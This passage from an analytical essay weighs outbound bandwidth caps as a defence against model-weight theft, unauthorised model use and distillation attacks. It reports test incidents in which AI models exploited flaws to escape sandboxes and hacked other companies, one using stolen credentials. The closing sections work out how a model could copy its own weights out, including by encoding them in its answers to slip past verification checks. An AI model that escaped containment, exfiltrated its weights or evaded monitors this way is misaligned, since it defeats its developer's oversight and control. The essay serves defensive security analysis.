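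Keys pass through any practical cap almost at once, and larger collections of records don't take long either. Uber told nearly 150,000 drivers that their names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers were among the stolen data. At a generous 1 KB each, those records would total 150 MB and pass through a 1 Mb/s cap in 20 minutes.

Among the secrets small enough to get past a size limit, training methods may be the most damaging for an AI developer to lose. A competitor with enough computing power could use them to train its own model, and they may stay useful for several generations of models, whereas the weights belong to only one.

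### Using the model where it stands

Greenblatt accepts in the Redwood Research post that someone who breaks into the servers could run the model there, without the owner's monitoring, instead of copying the weights. He thinks this is "considerably less bad" than losing the weights, though it could still cause huge problems, and he guesses that an intruder would find it hard to do for long without detection.

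Querying a model without permission is less bad than stealing its weights, mainly because the owner can stop it by finding the intruder and shutting them out. The intruder then has only the answers they've already received, whereas nobody can recall a stolen copy.

A cap barely restricts this kind of misuse because text is so small. At 16 bits per token, a 1 Mb/s link can carry 5.4 billion tokens a day, about as much as 34,000 people could read in eight hours. The output might not have to leave at all if the intruder used the model to search the developer's own systems for weaknesses.

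Criminals already steal access to models on a large scale. Greig describes "LLMjacking", in which they hijack a company's account with an AI provider and resell the access. Mandiant responded to several such cases in 2026. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some cases, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. Such sums should be easy to notice, which suggests that many companies don't watch their AI use closely.

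Mythos, the model Anthropic had kept back because of its hacking ability, may also have been used in this way. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside contractor's system. Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had got in, partly by using the access one member had as a contractor's employee. If so, the group could use the model without moving any of its weights. Account controls help against this kind of access, which outbound limits don't prevent.

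### Imitating a model through its answers

A competitor can also collect a model's answers and train another model to produce similar ones. AI researchers call this distillation, and developers often do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When outsiders do it without permission, security staff call it a distillation attack. Kutscher, who works for Google Cloud, lists these attacks among the threats to AI developers' intellectual property in 2026, but gives no figures for how common or successful they are.

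A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would take up 2 GB uncompressed, 1/250 the size of the 4-bit copy in the running example. That is a thousandth of the daily output of a service that generates a trillion tokens a day. A cap low enough to stop that much text from leaving would also block almost all customer traffic.

Checking answers against a trusted copy of the model doesn't help either, because the answers are genuine, so the operator has to look at who is asking. Limits on each account and checks for coordinated groups of accounts can slow the collection of answers. Keeping the model's reasoning inside the data centre probably also helps, because the imitator then sees only the answers.

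Models made by imitation typically perform significantly worse than the original, according to Brown and colleagues' review of earlier work. The imitator also learns only from the answers the service gives, so abilities that the developer has trained the model to withhold are harder to copy. Someone who steals the weights gets those abilities too.

Researchers have also recovered some actual weights through ordinary queries. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 study that extracted a model's exact final layer using only customer access. One layer is far from a working model, but even genuine answers can therefore reveal a little about the weights.

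### An AI system that moves its own weights

Greenblatt also wants upload limits to stop an AI model from copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. The same transfer-time formula applies, because bandwidth doesn't depend on who sends the data. To copy itself, the model would have to get access to its own weights, send out a usable copy, and find hardware that can run it.

Incidents during safety tests give some evidence about the first step. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, could find and exploit software flaws. According to Lupa.cz's *AI agenti OpenAI "utekli" z testovacího prostředí a hackli službu Hugging Face*, the models found an unknown flaw in their closed test environment and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, partly with stolen login details. Hugging Face's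 automatic systems detected and eventually stopped the attack.

Models from Anthropic and Meta also reached other companies' systems during tests after configuration errors gave them internet access, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. The company that ran Meta's test denied that its case involved an escape or a sophisticated attack.

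Neither article reports that a model tried to copy its weights. According to OpenAI's first account, its models were looking for the answers to the test. An agent's commands normally run on a separate machine from the one that holds its weights, so an agent that reaches the internet has not necessarily reached its weights. Still, models that can find unknown flaws and use stolen passwords have some of the skills they would need to reach their weights.

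The incidents matter for a size-based defence mainly because they show that software isolation can fail in ways nobody planned. If a model gained access to its weights and an open 10 Gb/s link, it could send the 4-bit copy in seven minutes, too fast for a person to intervene. With a hardware cap of 1 Mb/s on that link, it would need 46 days.

The copy would also need somewhere to run, though this may not be much of an obstacle. The Fireworks intruders ran their own workload on another company's machines, and a model with similar skills might do the same.

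The argument that stolen weights lose value with age does little to address the risk of a model trying to escape its developer's control. A thief who wants to sell access loses money when a better model comes out, but an escaping model might gain just as much from a copy that arrived two years late. In that case, delay would help only if the developer used the time to discover the attempt.

A model could also write its weights into its own answers if it had tools to read the files. At about 17 bits per token, a 4-bit copy would take about 235 billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, this would take 75 years in one conversation, but less than three days across 10,000 simultaneous conversations. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that its check offers no defence if revealing the weights is the model's intended behaviour. A trusted copy given the same input would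 produce the same text, so the answers would pass the check, and the operator would have to rely on the cap or on someone reading the answers.
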